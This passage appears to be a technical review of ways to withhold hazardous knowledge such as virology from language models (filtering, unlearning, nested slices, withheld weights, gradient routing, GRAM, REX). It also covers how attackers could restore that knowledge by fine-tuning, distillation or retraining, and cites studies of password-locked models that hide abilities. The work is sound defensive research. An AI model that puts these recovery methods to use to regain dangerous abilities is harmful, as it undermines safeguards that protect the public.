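The two studies set very different goals, which helps explain why one filtered model caught up after a hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a novel, while the models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted 300 million. The first model had to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. Much of what makes a medical paper predictable is its style, such as the order of the sections, the stock phrases and the way authors report statistics. A model can pick these up from a few papers without learning much medicine. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so it was probably not very good at predicting medical papers either, which made its loss easier to match. The models of O'Brien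 and colleagues had to answer specialised questions, which requires particular facts, and each fact has to appear somewhere in the training text.

Loss is therefore a poor guide to how quickly an attacker could regain dangerous knowledge. It is still useful for comparing treatments within one study, and here recovery took 20 times as much fine-tuning after suppression as after filtering alone. That ratio grew with model size, from 3 at 113 million parameters. But the 2.09 million tokens needed for recovery after suppression are only 0.01% of the model's original training data, and Glarou and Jaggi did not test dangerous subjects or larger models.

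### The scale of recovery cost

The next table puts the main results in one place.

| State of the ability | Study and model | Training data | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Taylor and colleagues, 70 billion parameters | Demonstration of the locked task | 1 example | Full performance |
| Hidden | Greenblatt and colleagues, 7 billion | Correct programs or mathematical solutions | 1 to a few examples | Most of the ability |
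| Hidden | Greenblatt and colleagues, 7 billion | Multiple-choice answers | A few hundred examples | Most of the ability |
| Unlearned (RMU) | Łucki and colleagues, 7 billion | Harmless texts | 10 examples | 61.6%, against 64.4% originally |
| Unlearned | Deeb and Roger, 8 billion | Other facts from the unlearned set | 628 questions | At least 88% of original accuracy |
| Never taught | Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion | Medical papers | 0.10 million tokens | Same loss as the unfiltered model |
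| Never taught, and suppressed | Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion | Medical papers | 2.09 million tokens | Same loss as the unfiltered model |
| Never taught | O’Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion | Papers on hazardous biology | About 300 million tokens | Substantial resistance throughout |

Hidden and unlearned abilities take overlapping amounts of fine-tuning to restore, and current evidence gives little reason to treat unlearning as a separate level of protection. Facts the model was never taught take much more fine-tuning when the test uses specialised questions. The exact differences in these amounts mean little because the studies used different models, subjects and goals.

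Every measure of resistance to fine-tuning also depends on the attack used. Deeb and Roger tested a model that its developers had protected against fine-tuning. They tried many training settings and were able to raise its accuracy to the level the original model reached with the same fine-tuning. A figure such as 300 million tokens therefore applies only to the attacks that were tried, and a better attack could lower it.

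### Where a rank-restricted model belongs

A developer might publish all the weights of a rank-based nested network, with code that runs it at a low rank. No study in the table tested this case, but the network's design suggests that it belongs with the hidden abilities on the scale, because the components that the low rank leaves out are still in the file.

An ability hidden by lowering a model's rank is probably the easiest kind of hidden ability to recover. Unlocking a password-locked model without the password takes at least some training, whereas raising the rank needs no examples and changes no weights. The subject restrictions that Vanagas and colleagues tested are just a longer list of rank settings, so they can be undone the same way.

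Disguising the components would make little difference. If the developer divided all the later ones by 1,000, the network would behave almost as if they were missing, and a test of its answers might suggest that the knowledge was gone. But a user could undo the change by finding a single multiplier. El Feghali and colleagues propose rearranging the weights with a secret key to try to make that kind of search impractical.

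The low scores that Rauba and colleagues got from a probe at extreme ranks are consistent with this inference, because the probe tested the computation at those ranks, not what the unused components store. A user would have to relearn what those components alone contained only if they were deleted from the published file.

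## Can a slice released without the remainder be trained up to the full model?

A slice released without the remainder could probably be trained up to the full model, but for a general-purpose language model this would take a large share of the computing needed to train the full model from scratch, because the slice would have to relearn whatever was stored only in the remainder. When researchers fine-tuned nested slices of image-recognition networks without enlarging them, the extra training closed less than a quarter of the gap to a larger network. No one seems to have published a serious attempt with a nested language model, so the evidence there is indirect.

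A user could keep training the slice at its own size, or add new parameters in place of the missing ones. If the developer hosts the full model, the user could also train the slice to copy that model's answers.

### Training the slice at its own size

*BigNAS* (2020) describes a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and contains many smaller networks, or slices. Of four chosen slices, the smallest labelled 76.5% of test images correctly and the largest 80.9%. Each slice was then trained for 25 more passes through the training images at several learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights. The smallest slice stayed at 76.5% at the lowest rate and fell to 74.6% at the highest.

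Cai and colleagues had slightly more success. One slice of their once-for-all network rose from 76.0% to 76.4% after 25 extra passes and to 76.9% after 75. A larger sub-network reached 80.0%, also after 75 extra passes. The smaller slice therefore closed 0.9 points of the 4-point gap.

The gains were probably small because joint training had already brought the slices close to what their size allows. An ordinary network has much more to regain after pruning, because its remaining weights were never trained to work without the missing ones. Retraining largely repairs this damage, so a pruned model's strong recovery is weak evidence that a nested slice could improve as much.

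Companies that make small models from large ones also have the large model to start from, which a user with only the slice lacks. Godey and Artzi point out that methods such as Nemotron Elastic are cheap because someone has already paid to train the large model.

Language models may have more room to improve at a fixed size, because they usually keep getting better with more text. When Godey and Artzi trained a 500-million-parameter model separately, it averaged 46.1% on their seven tests after 23 billion tokens and 47.0% after 35 billion. Their slice of that size is 6.8 points below the full network. If every further 52% increase in tokens added another 0.9 points, closing the gap would take about 800 billion tokens. That is more than three times the computing needed to train the full network from scratch. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from just two scores, but it suggests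 that training the slice at its own size is inefficient even if it works.

However, a model's size doesn't permanently limit its performance. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the small E2B model roughly matches Google's older Gemma 3 27B with a tenth of the parameters. Google achieved this by developing a new generation of models, not by fine-tuning an old small one. Still, a newer small open model may eventually match a large model that a developer withheld earlier.

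### Catching up on one task

A small model can catch up with a larger one on a single task much sooner than it can in general. *Fine-Tuning Gemma 4 Edge Models for MATLAB Signal-Processing Code* (2026) tested E2B and the larger E4B on writing signal-processing code. Before fine-tuning, E2B passed 18 test runs and E4B passed 32. Training a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, raised E2B to 37. E2B then matched the untuned E4B, since the difference between 37 and 32 was not statistically significant. The same kind of training raised E4B to 47, so the larger model was still ahead when both were fine-tuned.

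Tasks that need a lot of knowledge look harder. *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) reports results on 325 medical licensing questions translated into Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. After fine-tuning, E2B answered 26% correctly, about chance for four-option questions, while E4B answered 46%. The smaller model may have struggled with the language as much as with the medicine. It is also unclear whether E2B is nested in E4B in this generation, so both comparisons show only the effect a difference in size can have.

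The closest result for a nested language model comes from Zaccone and colleagues, whose slice of Llama 3.2 remained far behind the full-size version in mathematics after light fine-tuning. They weren't trying to make the slice catch up, and longer training might have narrowed the gap.

Regaining a benchmark score is also different from regaining the full model's abilities. In *Labadain-MedQA*, a 12-billion-parameter model scored 55.2% on the medical questions. Storing its weights at lower precision reduced the score to 48.6%, and fine-tuning raised it to 53.9%. But the fine-tuning taught the model to answer medical questions in Tetun, so the higher score doesn't show whether its programming ability or knowledge of history also recovered.

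An attacker who wants help with one dangerous task may not need those other abilities, and the MATLAB result suggests that recovering some skills could take little training. A developer should therefore measure recovery separately for each ability it wants to withhold.

### Adding new parameters

The user can also add new layers or neurons to the slice until it is the size of the full network, and train them. Researchers call this model growth, and they normally use it to reduce the computation needed to train a large model. How much computation it saves depends on how much of what the small network learned remains useful in the larger one.

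Growing a network works badly if its original weights can't change, as Yu and colleagues found with their frozen image network. A user who has downloaded a slice can train all of its weights, so that result is closer to a worst case.

Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, measured how much computing a user saves by starting from trained parts that don't fit together. They wanted strangers to be able to train a model jointly without any of them leaving with a working copy. Each participant holds a few layers, and the system regularly inserts a random invertible matrix T between neighbouring layers, followed by its inverse:

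x · V · U = x · (V · T) · (T⁻¹ · U)

V is the last matrix held by one participant, and U is the first matrix held by the next. The first participant stores V · T and the second stores T⁻¹ · U, where T is an invertible matrix. T and T⁻¹ cancel, so the model's answers stay the same. But T keeps changing, so a layer copied before a change doesn't fit a neighbouring layer copied after it.

To test the protection, Long and colleagues joined mismatched layers from a 1-billion-parameter model. The resulting model's perplexity started above 60,000, about as bad as with random weights. Retraining it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the tokens needed to reach that point from scratch, so having every layer in mismatched form saved at most 40% of the tokens.

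A slice has only some of the full model's parameters, but they already work together. Starting from a slice could save more or less than 40%, so that figure is only a rough guide to how much training it might take to grow the slice into the full model.

### A worked example

A common estimate of training compute is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Running the network takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and calculating how to change the weights takes about four more. This estimate omits some of the computation for attention, which is small for short texts.

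Suppose Godey and Artzi had published their 500-million-parameter slice and withheld the other 2.7 billion parameters. The full network has 3.2 billion parameters and trained on 35 billion tokens, so training it from scratch takes

6 × 3.2 billion × 35 billion ≈ 6.7 × 10²⁰ operations

The next table compares this with other ways of using the slice, assuming the user has text as good as the developer's, knows the design, and trains as skilfully. The reduced token counts in the last two rows come from other experiments, and nobody has tested them on a slice.

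| What the user does | Tokens | Operations | Share of training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the full-size network from scratch | 35 billion | 6.7 × 10²⁰ | 100% |
| Trains the slice at its own size | 35 billion more | 1.05 × 10²⁰ | 16%, but probably stays well below the full model |
| Freezes the slice and trains 2.7 billion new parameters on top | 35 billion | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 90% |
| Adds the new parameters and trains everything, with the 40% saving that Long and colleagues found | 21 billion | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 60% |
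| Does the same using the full model's predictions, with 2.4 times less data | 14.6 billion | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 42% |

In the third row, the slice runs but is not trained, so it takes two operations per parameter instead of six. The total per token is 2 × 0.5 billion + 6 × 2.7 billion = 17.2 billion operations, compared with 19.2 billion for training everything. The saving is small because the slice has only 16% of the parameters. A much larger saving would require the slice to reduce the number of tokens needed to train the new parameters, and its effect on that number is unknown.

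Training from scratch also sets an upper limit on the computation needed to obtain the full model, since a user can always ignore the slice. In this example the limit is very low. Godey and Artzi estimate that their nested run used 7.0 × 10²¹ operations. This is about ten times the estimate above because they multiply the running time by the chip's peak speed, and chips run well below their peak. Dividing their figure by that peak speed gives a running time of about 18 days on a single Nvidia B200 chip. Anyone who could rent one for a few weeks could train the full model on public text, so withholding the remainder would protect almost nothing.

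The outcome is very different for a leading system that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. If the same percentages held, 42% of $300 million would be $126 million, which a large company or a state could afford but most attackers could not. How well withholding the remainder protects a model therefore depends mainly on how expensive the full model is to reproduce, and the protection weakens as training gets cheaper.

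### Learning from the full model's outputs

If the developer hosts the full model, a user can collect its answers and train the slice to reproduce them. This is distillation again, but without the developer's help. The 2.4 in the table comes from earlier work cited by Godey and Artzi, in which a larger model's saved predictions reduced the data needed for training by that factor. Those predictions gave scores for the possible next tokens. A hosted model may return only text, which contains less information, so the reduction could be smaller.

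The slice may also gain less from distillation than an ordinary small model would. It was trained with the full network as its teacher, so the published weights already include some of the benefit.

Access tiers hinder distillation because a user confined to the slice can't query the full model. An attacker would need a trusted account, or help from someone who has one. Distillation also teaches mainly what the questions cover, so an attacker trying to recover a dangerous subject would have to ask a great many questions about it, and the developer could notice and close the account. Neither obstacle protects the developer if a similar model is openly available, since an attacker can use any capable model as the teacher.

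### Models with some of the weights withheld

Several researchers have studied models that run on a customer's own computers with some of the weights kept in secure hardware. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests how well an attacker could replace the hidden part. The attacker knows the model's design, fills the hidden layers with random weights, and trains the result on 51,000 answers from the complete model. The paper divides the copy's score by the original's on each of a range of tests, then averages the ratios.

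| Layers withheld | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22.8% | 25.9% |
| All but the first six | 21.8% | 24.4% |
| Only the first two (70 billion) or the first one (7 billion) | 21.9% | 25.3% |
| Only the last one | 77.9% | 86.5% |

A ratio of 22% means the attacker recovered almost nothing, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. On a two-option test where the original scores 80%, guessing scores 50%, which gives a ratio of 62.5%. With the first layers hidden, the copies scored essentially zero on programming, mathematics and factual recall.

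How much an attacker could recover depended heavily on which layers were hidden. Hiding the first layer of the smaller model was as effective as hiding everything, but an attacker could largely replace the last layer. With 500,000 answers instead of 51,000, the ratio rose from 86.5% to 96.9% when the last layer was hidden, but only from 25.3% to 25.8% when the first was. Factual recall was the slowest to return. In the 70-billion-parameter model with its last layer hidden, the copy regained 99% of the original's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning but only 40% on one set of factual questions.

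Huang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why early layers matter more. It covers an infinitely deep network made only of attention layers. In such a network, replacing an early enough layer with a randomly trained one removes nearly all the differences between tokens in the output. But the theorem seems to apply equally to the original network, whose layers were also trained from a random start, so the experiments are better evidence.

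These results are relevant to Godey and Artzi's design, in which the slice is the first 24 layers and the remainder is the last 15. A slice needs the first layers to run, so the developer can't hide the ones that were hardest to replace. However, the remainder holds 84% of the parameters, far more than one layer. The deployment in the second row of the table is the closest match, since it also publishes early layers and hides the rest, and there the attacker recovered nothing. But that deployment also added noise to the model's outputs, and its six public layers had never been trained to work alone. Godey and Artzi's slice, by contrast, gets 87% of the full network's average score before the user does any training, although guessing inflates this ratio too.

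The attacks were also small. Even at 500 tokens each, 500,000 answers come to 250 million tokens, less than 1% of the 35 billion used to train Godey and Artzi's network. A random network can't become a capable language model on so little text, which is why the attacker did so badly when every layer was hidden. The experiments show that a small attack fails when the early layers are missing, but they don't show how well a larger one would do.

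*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaLoc, a method that removes a network's most important neurons, the 5% with the largest weights, and keeps them as a key. This is almost the opposite of a nested network, where the released slice contains the most important neurons. Without its key, a classifier for 100 kinds of image scored 1%, the same as guessing.

After an attacker fine-tuned the locked models on up to 20% of the training images, the models scored at most 28.3% on a set of clothing pictures, 26.6% on CIFAR-10 and 6.1% on the set with 100 classes. With the key, they scored 92.6%, 91.3% and 88.9%.

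The low scores probably reflect a weak attack more than a strong lock. Twenty percent of the clothing set is 12,000 pictures, and even a simple classifier trained from scratch on that many usually gets more than 80% right, so the attacker would have done better without the locked model. In the same paper, Wang and colleagues took models protected by three older locks and fine-tuned them on new sets of images, and those models reached 76% to 93% without their keys.

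*Gradient Immunity* (2026) considers open models in which a small set of safety-critical weights stays protected while users train the rest. It assumes attackers won't replace or retrain the protected part, because this would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That is reasonable for a casual attacker, but it excludes the main threat to a published slice, which is that someone replaces the missing part. The paper's results therefore don't show how hard that would be.

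### Does nesting help the person retraining?

A nested slice may be a better starting point than a separately trained model of the same size, because it was trained as part of the larger network. In Godey and Artzi's design, the withheld layers take the slice's output as their input, so adding the withheld weights would turn the slice into the full model. For an ordinary small model, there is no guarantee that any additional weights would do this. Training the slice still might not find the withheld weights or others as good, and no one has compared the two starting points.

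The failed growth experiment by Yu and colleagues fits this idea. Their small network was trained alone, so its frozen weights had never been trained with outer ones. New parameters might do better around a nested slice, because its weights were trained with outer weights, but this is a conjecture.

Joint training seems to make the slice itself somewhat better. In *BigNAS*, the smallest network scored 76.5% as a slice but 75.3% when trained alone from scratch. It reached 76.3% when trained jointly with a larger network that acted as its teacher, which suggests the larger network accounts for most of the difference.

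The evidence from language models is mixed. Godey and Artzi's slice predicted scientific papers slightly better than a separate model of the same size (perplexity per byte of 2.497 versus 2.530), but biomedical papers slightly worse (2.090 versus 2.065). This might mildly reassure a developer who wants to withhold biology, but the comparison is based on one training run of each kind.

The slice could also contain useful information that doesn't show in its answers. Its weights were trained to reduce the losses of all three sizes, so some weights may compute things that mainly help the outer layers. New outer layers could then learn to use this information faster than they could learn it from scratch.

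*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses a toy example to show how weights can differ in this way while the model's behaviour stays the same. A language model turns a news article into a list of numbers, h, and two matrices then help to sort it into one of four topics:

z = A · (s · B) · h

The published version sets A to zero, so z is always zero and the answer does not depend on the article. B keeps its trained values, multiplied by a scale s. The experiment used fourteen scales from 1 down to 0, and all the versions gave identical answers.

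The versions should recover at very different speeds when a user retrains A. Each training step changes A in proportion to A's input, which is proportional to s. The change is then multiplied by that same input, so the first step changes z in proportion to s². At s = 0.05, its effect is 1/400 of the effect at s = 1. A user who worked out the reason could compensate with a higher learning rate, except at s = 0, where B is gone.

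The example favours the user more than a published slice would, because B holds most of the solution and only A is missing. Even so, it means a developer can't judge from a slice's answers alone how fast it will recover. A fair comparison between a slice and a separately trained model would require adding new parameters to both and retraining them.

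## Does deleting domain modules before release hold up better?

Deleting a domain's modules before release holds up much better against fine-tuning than unlearning does. In the tests so far, a model with a subject's modules deleted was about as hard to retrain on that subject as one never trained on the relevant texts. But those tests gave the attacker very little text to train on. Someone with a good collection of virology papers could probably restore much of the missing ability with about 1% of the original training compute or less, because virology is all that the published model lacks. Growing a size-graded slice into the full model would take far more compute, but the slice may already contain a good deal of virology knowledge.

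### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, a virology paper changes weights all over the network, so no single part can be cut out afterwards. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling which weights each text can change. Training works out these changes by going backwards through the network from the loss, calculating how much each unit contributed to the error. Gradient routing adds a mask to this calculation:

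D(v) = sum over u of α(v,u) × D(u) × (effect of v on u)

D(v) is the contribution assigned to unit v, which feeds into the units u. The mask α depends on the text. Where α is 1, training proceeds as usual, and where it is 0, the text cannot change the weights behind that connection. The prediction still uses the whole network.

Cloud and colleagues make a subject removable by adding extra neurons to a network and training it from scratch while steering the subject's texts towards those neurons. They then delete the neurons and repair the damage with a little further training on other texts.

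One experiment compared removal methods, including gradient routing and data filtering, on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The material to remove was any story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. When every such story was labeled, the effect of data filtering was the hardest to undo by retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

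Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to what they call absorption. The extra neurons learn about forests from labelled forest stories. When an unlabelled forest story comes up, those neurons already help predict it, which leaves less error for the other neurons to learn from. In another experiment, the team steered only the word "California" to one position in the network's internal lists of numbers, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that position.

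A virology test on a model with 700 million parameters was less convincing. Deleting the chosen neurons initially raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 on hazardous biology. After repair and retraining on two hazardous texts, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology and 0.03 above it on web text. The removal was therefore somewhat selective, but retraining on two texts is a very small attack.

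### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the separation stricter. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves some neurons and attention heads for the subject and treats each text according to its label:

| Text | Parts of the network that run | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject | All | Only the reserved ones |
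| Labelled as something else | All but the reserved ones | All but the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The original masks interrupted the backward pass, which distorted the updates to earlier layers and still let the subject's texts change some general weights. Shilov and colleagues run the full backward pass, then cancel the updates to the general weights.

Researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed biology. Then they fine-tuned it on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything.

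| How biology was removed | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Biology makes up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens in this dataset, or about 137 million. Recovery after masking therefore took two thirds as much biology text as the encyclopedia contains, which looks much more like relearning than elicitation. A small part of the masked model's resistance came from its being slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models of equal general ability, the masked model recovered in about as many steps as the model trained without biology articles.

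The drawback for access tiers is that trusted users get a poor biology model. Before the deletion, the network predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. Looser masking raised this to 70%, but 12% remained after the deletion, compared with 5% after filtering.

### How GRAM works

Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, to give trusted users a model that is good at the sensitive subjects while keeping those subjects removable. Each MLP block adds up the results of a large core and of the domain modules that are switched on:

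h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the list of numbers entering the block, E₁ is the core and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. Switching a module off is enough in a hosted model. For a public release, the developer would delete its weights from the file.

The label on each batch of training text determines what runs and what changes:

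| Batch | What runs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Core (general text) | The core and, with probability p_cr, one random module | Everything that runs |
| Auxiliary (text from one domain) | The core and that domain's module | The module always, and the core with probability p_as |

"Core" in the last column includes the attention parts and everything else the domains share. Auxiliary spread, p_as, controls how much the shared weights learn from sensitive text. Core robustness, p_cr, trains the core to work with and without modules. The auxiliary factor, p_af, controls how often training draws on each domain, so that a small collection of texts can appear several times.

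### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report nearly all their results as compute ratios. Suppose a reference model trains on all the data for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology is 2.9 after 6,000 steps and 2.8 at the end. A restricted model with a virology loss of 2.9 then has a compute ratio of 0.6, because the reference model needed 60% of its training to reach that loss.

Loss falls slowly late in training, so a low ratio can correspond to a small difference in loss. If loss were proportional to steps^(−0.1), for example, a model with a ratio of 0.5 would have a loss only 7% higher than the reference model's.

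### Children's stories

The first experiment used 2 million children's stories in 48 categories and models with 26 million parameters. Four of the categories, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, each had a module. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with data filtering and four other methods, two of which are in the table below. The LoRA method trains one model on the core stories only, freezes it, and adds an adapter for each sensitive category. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, trains a finished model to spread its next-token probabilities as evenly as possible on forbidden text.

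The table gives average compute ratios. The last column is the ratio in the removed categories after fine-tuning on 128 passages from each.

| Method | Core | Retained categories | Removed categories | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

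Fine-tuning raised the ratio by 0.09 for both GRAM and filtering, so there is no sign that GRAM's core retained hidden knowledge of the removed categories. MaxEnt recovered almost completely. LoRA seems to remove the most, but its core is also weaker. The ratio for removed categories divided by the ratio for the core is 0.81 or 0.82 for GRAM, filtering and LoRA.

GRAM stays fluent with a module turned off. In one example, it was given the opening of a story in which a strange whirring noise wakes someone before dawn. It continued with a small alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots in the fields when it was off.

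Raising auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 improved the retained categories from 0.88 to 1.04 but also raised the removed ones from 0.69 to 0.89. A developer therefore has to choose between a better model for trusted users and a cleaner removal. Core robustness works best at a moderate value. At the maximum value, the core came to rely on having a module switched on, and its ratio fell to 0.79 when all modules were off.

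### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main experiment trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Lisp, a little-used programming language, stood in for a company's private code. The general text included papers from other fields in the same format, so a model couldn't improve much on virology papers just by learning the format.

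GRAM and LoRA came close to data filtering on general text, retained domains and removed domains, and stayed close after fine-tuning on the removed domains. With the virology module or adapter on, the compute ratio for virology was about 0.98 for GRAM and about 0.95 for LoRA. MaxEnt again lost most of its effect under fine-tuning. Filtering needed a separate training run for each of the five combinations tested, whereas GRAM produced all five from one run that used the same total compute as the reference model.

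GRAM did better than LoRA when several domains were on at once. With all four modules active, it predicted virology as well as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained that way. Adding four LoRA adapters together made every domain worse. A hosting company could therefore use GRAM for all sixteen combinations of the four domains. It could also multiply a module's output by a number between 0 and 1. Ability in that domain rises smoothly as the number increases, and general performance stays the same. This would allow several tiers within one subject, though only in a hosted model.

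If a developer has good labels and only wants to publish the restricted version, data filtering is simpler and removes the domains at least as well. The modules are worth the extra work if the developer also wants to serve the full version.

### An attacker with more text

The fine-tuning test in the 800-million-parameter experiment used 512 passages from each removed domain, about 0.5 million tokens, or 1.3% of the domain's original training text. Training ran for up to 200 passes over this text, and Roland and colleagues kept the best result. They describe this as a limited adversary and expect partial recovery, even from filtered models, when the attacker has much more text or compute. The test is good for finding leftover knowledge that a few examples could bring out, but it doesn't measure how well the restriction would withstand an attacker who sets out to reteach the subject.

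The LoRA comparison gives some idea of how well deletion holds up, although Roland and colleagues don't present it as an attack. It starts from a model that has never trained on the four domains, which is roughly what a user would have after downloading GRAM without its modules. Training the virology adapter on about 40 million tokens of virology papers and the same amount of general text raises the compute ratio to about 0.95. Those 80 million tokens are 0.5% of the text used to train the core. The papers came from Europe PMC, a public repository, so an attacker could download them too.

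The reference model was easy to match because it was trained on only 40 million tokens of virology, and the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted fine-tuning far longer on specialised questions. Even so, deleting a module protects a subject mainly when good training text on it is hard to get. A developer who deletes a module can't rely on computing costs to stop an attacker, though it might be able to if it withheld most of a very expensive model.

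### Missing labels

Real training data contains sensitive text that nobody has labelled. To imitate this, Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels in an experiment with 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general text, so they learned from its sensitive parts. GRAM ran and updated the core and all the modules together on unlabelled text. With every sensitive domain switched off, the average compute ratio on those domains was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, GRAM's ratio was slightly lower than theirs, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

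Absorption is the likely explanation, and Shilov and colleagues measured it more directly. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories, intending to remove its Spanish afterwards, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the general weights. Leakage was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

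In both experiments, labels were missing at random, so the unlabelled texts resembled the labelled ones. A real classifier would tend to miss unusual texts, such as a dangerous method described in a chemistry forum, and the modules might not absorb those. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question. They also had to make the modules much smaller to get good results with half the labels, so a developer may need to know roughly how bad the labels are before training starts.

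### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training text in proportion. GRAM, LoRA and filtering gave similar results at nearly every size. In larger models, the compute ratio for removed domains was lower and fine-tuning recovered less. They suggest that small models learn mostly general features of language, which help with every subject, while larger ones also learn specialised facts that a restricted model can't pick up elsewhere.

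Part of the improvement under fine-tuning comes from the design of the test. The attacker always had 0.5 million tokens per domain, which was about 22% of the domain's training text for the smallest model but 0.2% for the largest. An attacker whose supply of text grew with the model might do as well against a large model as against a small one. The ratio is also measured against a reference model that improves with size. Larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge in their summary.

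The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did better on retained virology than the trend predicted. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients at that size, which made the model's setting for repeating sensitive text too high. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied gradient routing to models of up to 32 billion parameters. However, it added adapters to finished models to isolate unwanted behaviour, rather than separating knowledge during pre-training.

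### Removing single sources

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) isolates individual documents instead of broad subjects. In the main experiment, each MLP block has 500 shared neurons and 8,000 others called sinks. Every Wikipedia article uses the shared neurons and 100 of the sinks, which a random-number generator picks using the article's title. No mask stops the shared neurons from learning, but facts found in only one article still collect in its sinks because few other articles change those weights. Facts found in many articles collect in the shared neurons.

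In a 1-billion-parameter model trained on about 6 million articles, switching off an article's sinks removed the facts found only in that article and kept those it shared with others. The result closely matched retraining without the article. In a second experiment, Ghosal and colleagues treated the Harry Potter books as a single source. After switching off its sinks, they fine-tuned the model on some of the text, and it relearned the rest no faster than a model that had never seen the books. By contrast, ten fine-tuning steps were enough to reverse unlearning with NPO.

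This is useful for a copyright claim against one book, but harder to apply to dangerous knowledge in published weights. The sinks have to be deleted, since anyone could regenerate the selection from the title. The sinks of different articles also overlap, so deleting those of 100 articles would remove about 1 − (1 − 100/8,000)¹⁰⁰, or 72%, of the pool and damage much of the model's other knowledge. A developer would therefore have to group the dangerous texts into one source before training. Even then, facts that appear in several other sources would survive in the shared neurons.

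### Finished models and instruction tuning

GRAM's results concern prediction loss in models without instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Roland and colleagues don't know whether that training would strengthen or weaken the separation. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from larger models and multiple-choice tests.

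The method, REX, works on finished mixture-of-experts models, which divide each MLP block into many small "experts" and choose a few of them for each token. REX copies the experts whose use rises most on hazardous text compared with general text, trains the copies on hazardous text and the originals on general text, and deletes the copies. It then applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 83.2% to 32.4%. Putting the deleted experts back raised it to 80.8%, so trusted users could still use the full version.

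After instruction tuning on 250 million tokens, the REX model scored 42.8%, while a version unlearned with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. However, Jin, Ma and colleagues tuned the REX model with its extra experts in place and deleted them afterwards, which also removed whatever those experts had relearned. Someone who downloads the public version would be tuning a model without those experts to absorb the hazardous knowledge. The comparison therefore shows that a developer can tune the model before release without undoing the restriction, but it doesn't test an outside attack.

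Deletion also caused only part of the final drop in accuracy. In Intern-S2, another of the models, deleting the experts lowered biology accuracy from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU step then lowered it to 29.6%. Most of the drop came from RMU, a kind of unlearning that fine-tuning usually reverses. This is a reason to prefer separating the knowledge from the start of training, if the developer has the resources.

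### Entangled and re-derived knowledge

No way of arranging the weights can separate two abilities that depend on the same knowledge. Cloud and colleagues point out that a model might learn enough to help with biological weapons from general biology alone. The REX results also show this overlap, since removing hazardous biology lowered scores on MMLU's general exam. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the exam's questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall, so a biology student would notice the restriction far more than a law student.

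A capable model might also work out what it was never taught. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Roland and colleagues' version of the post there asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can keep learning and re-derive missing knowledge. The reply concedes that an advanced model given a lot of virology in its prompt might derive dangerous instructions from it. But the developer of a closed model could monitor the prompt and step in before the model answers. Deriving the knowledge would also take extra computing, since the model might first have to process millions of tokens of virology. Leaving the knowledge out should therefore be at least as safe as leaving it in.

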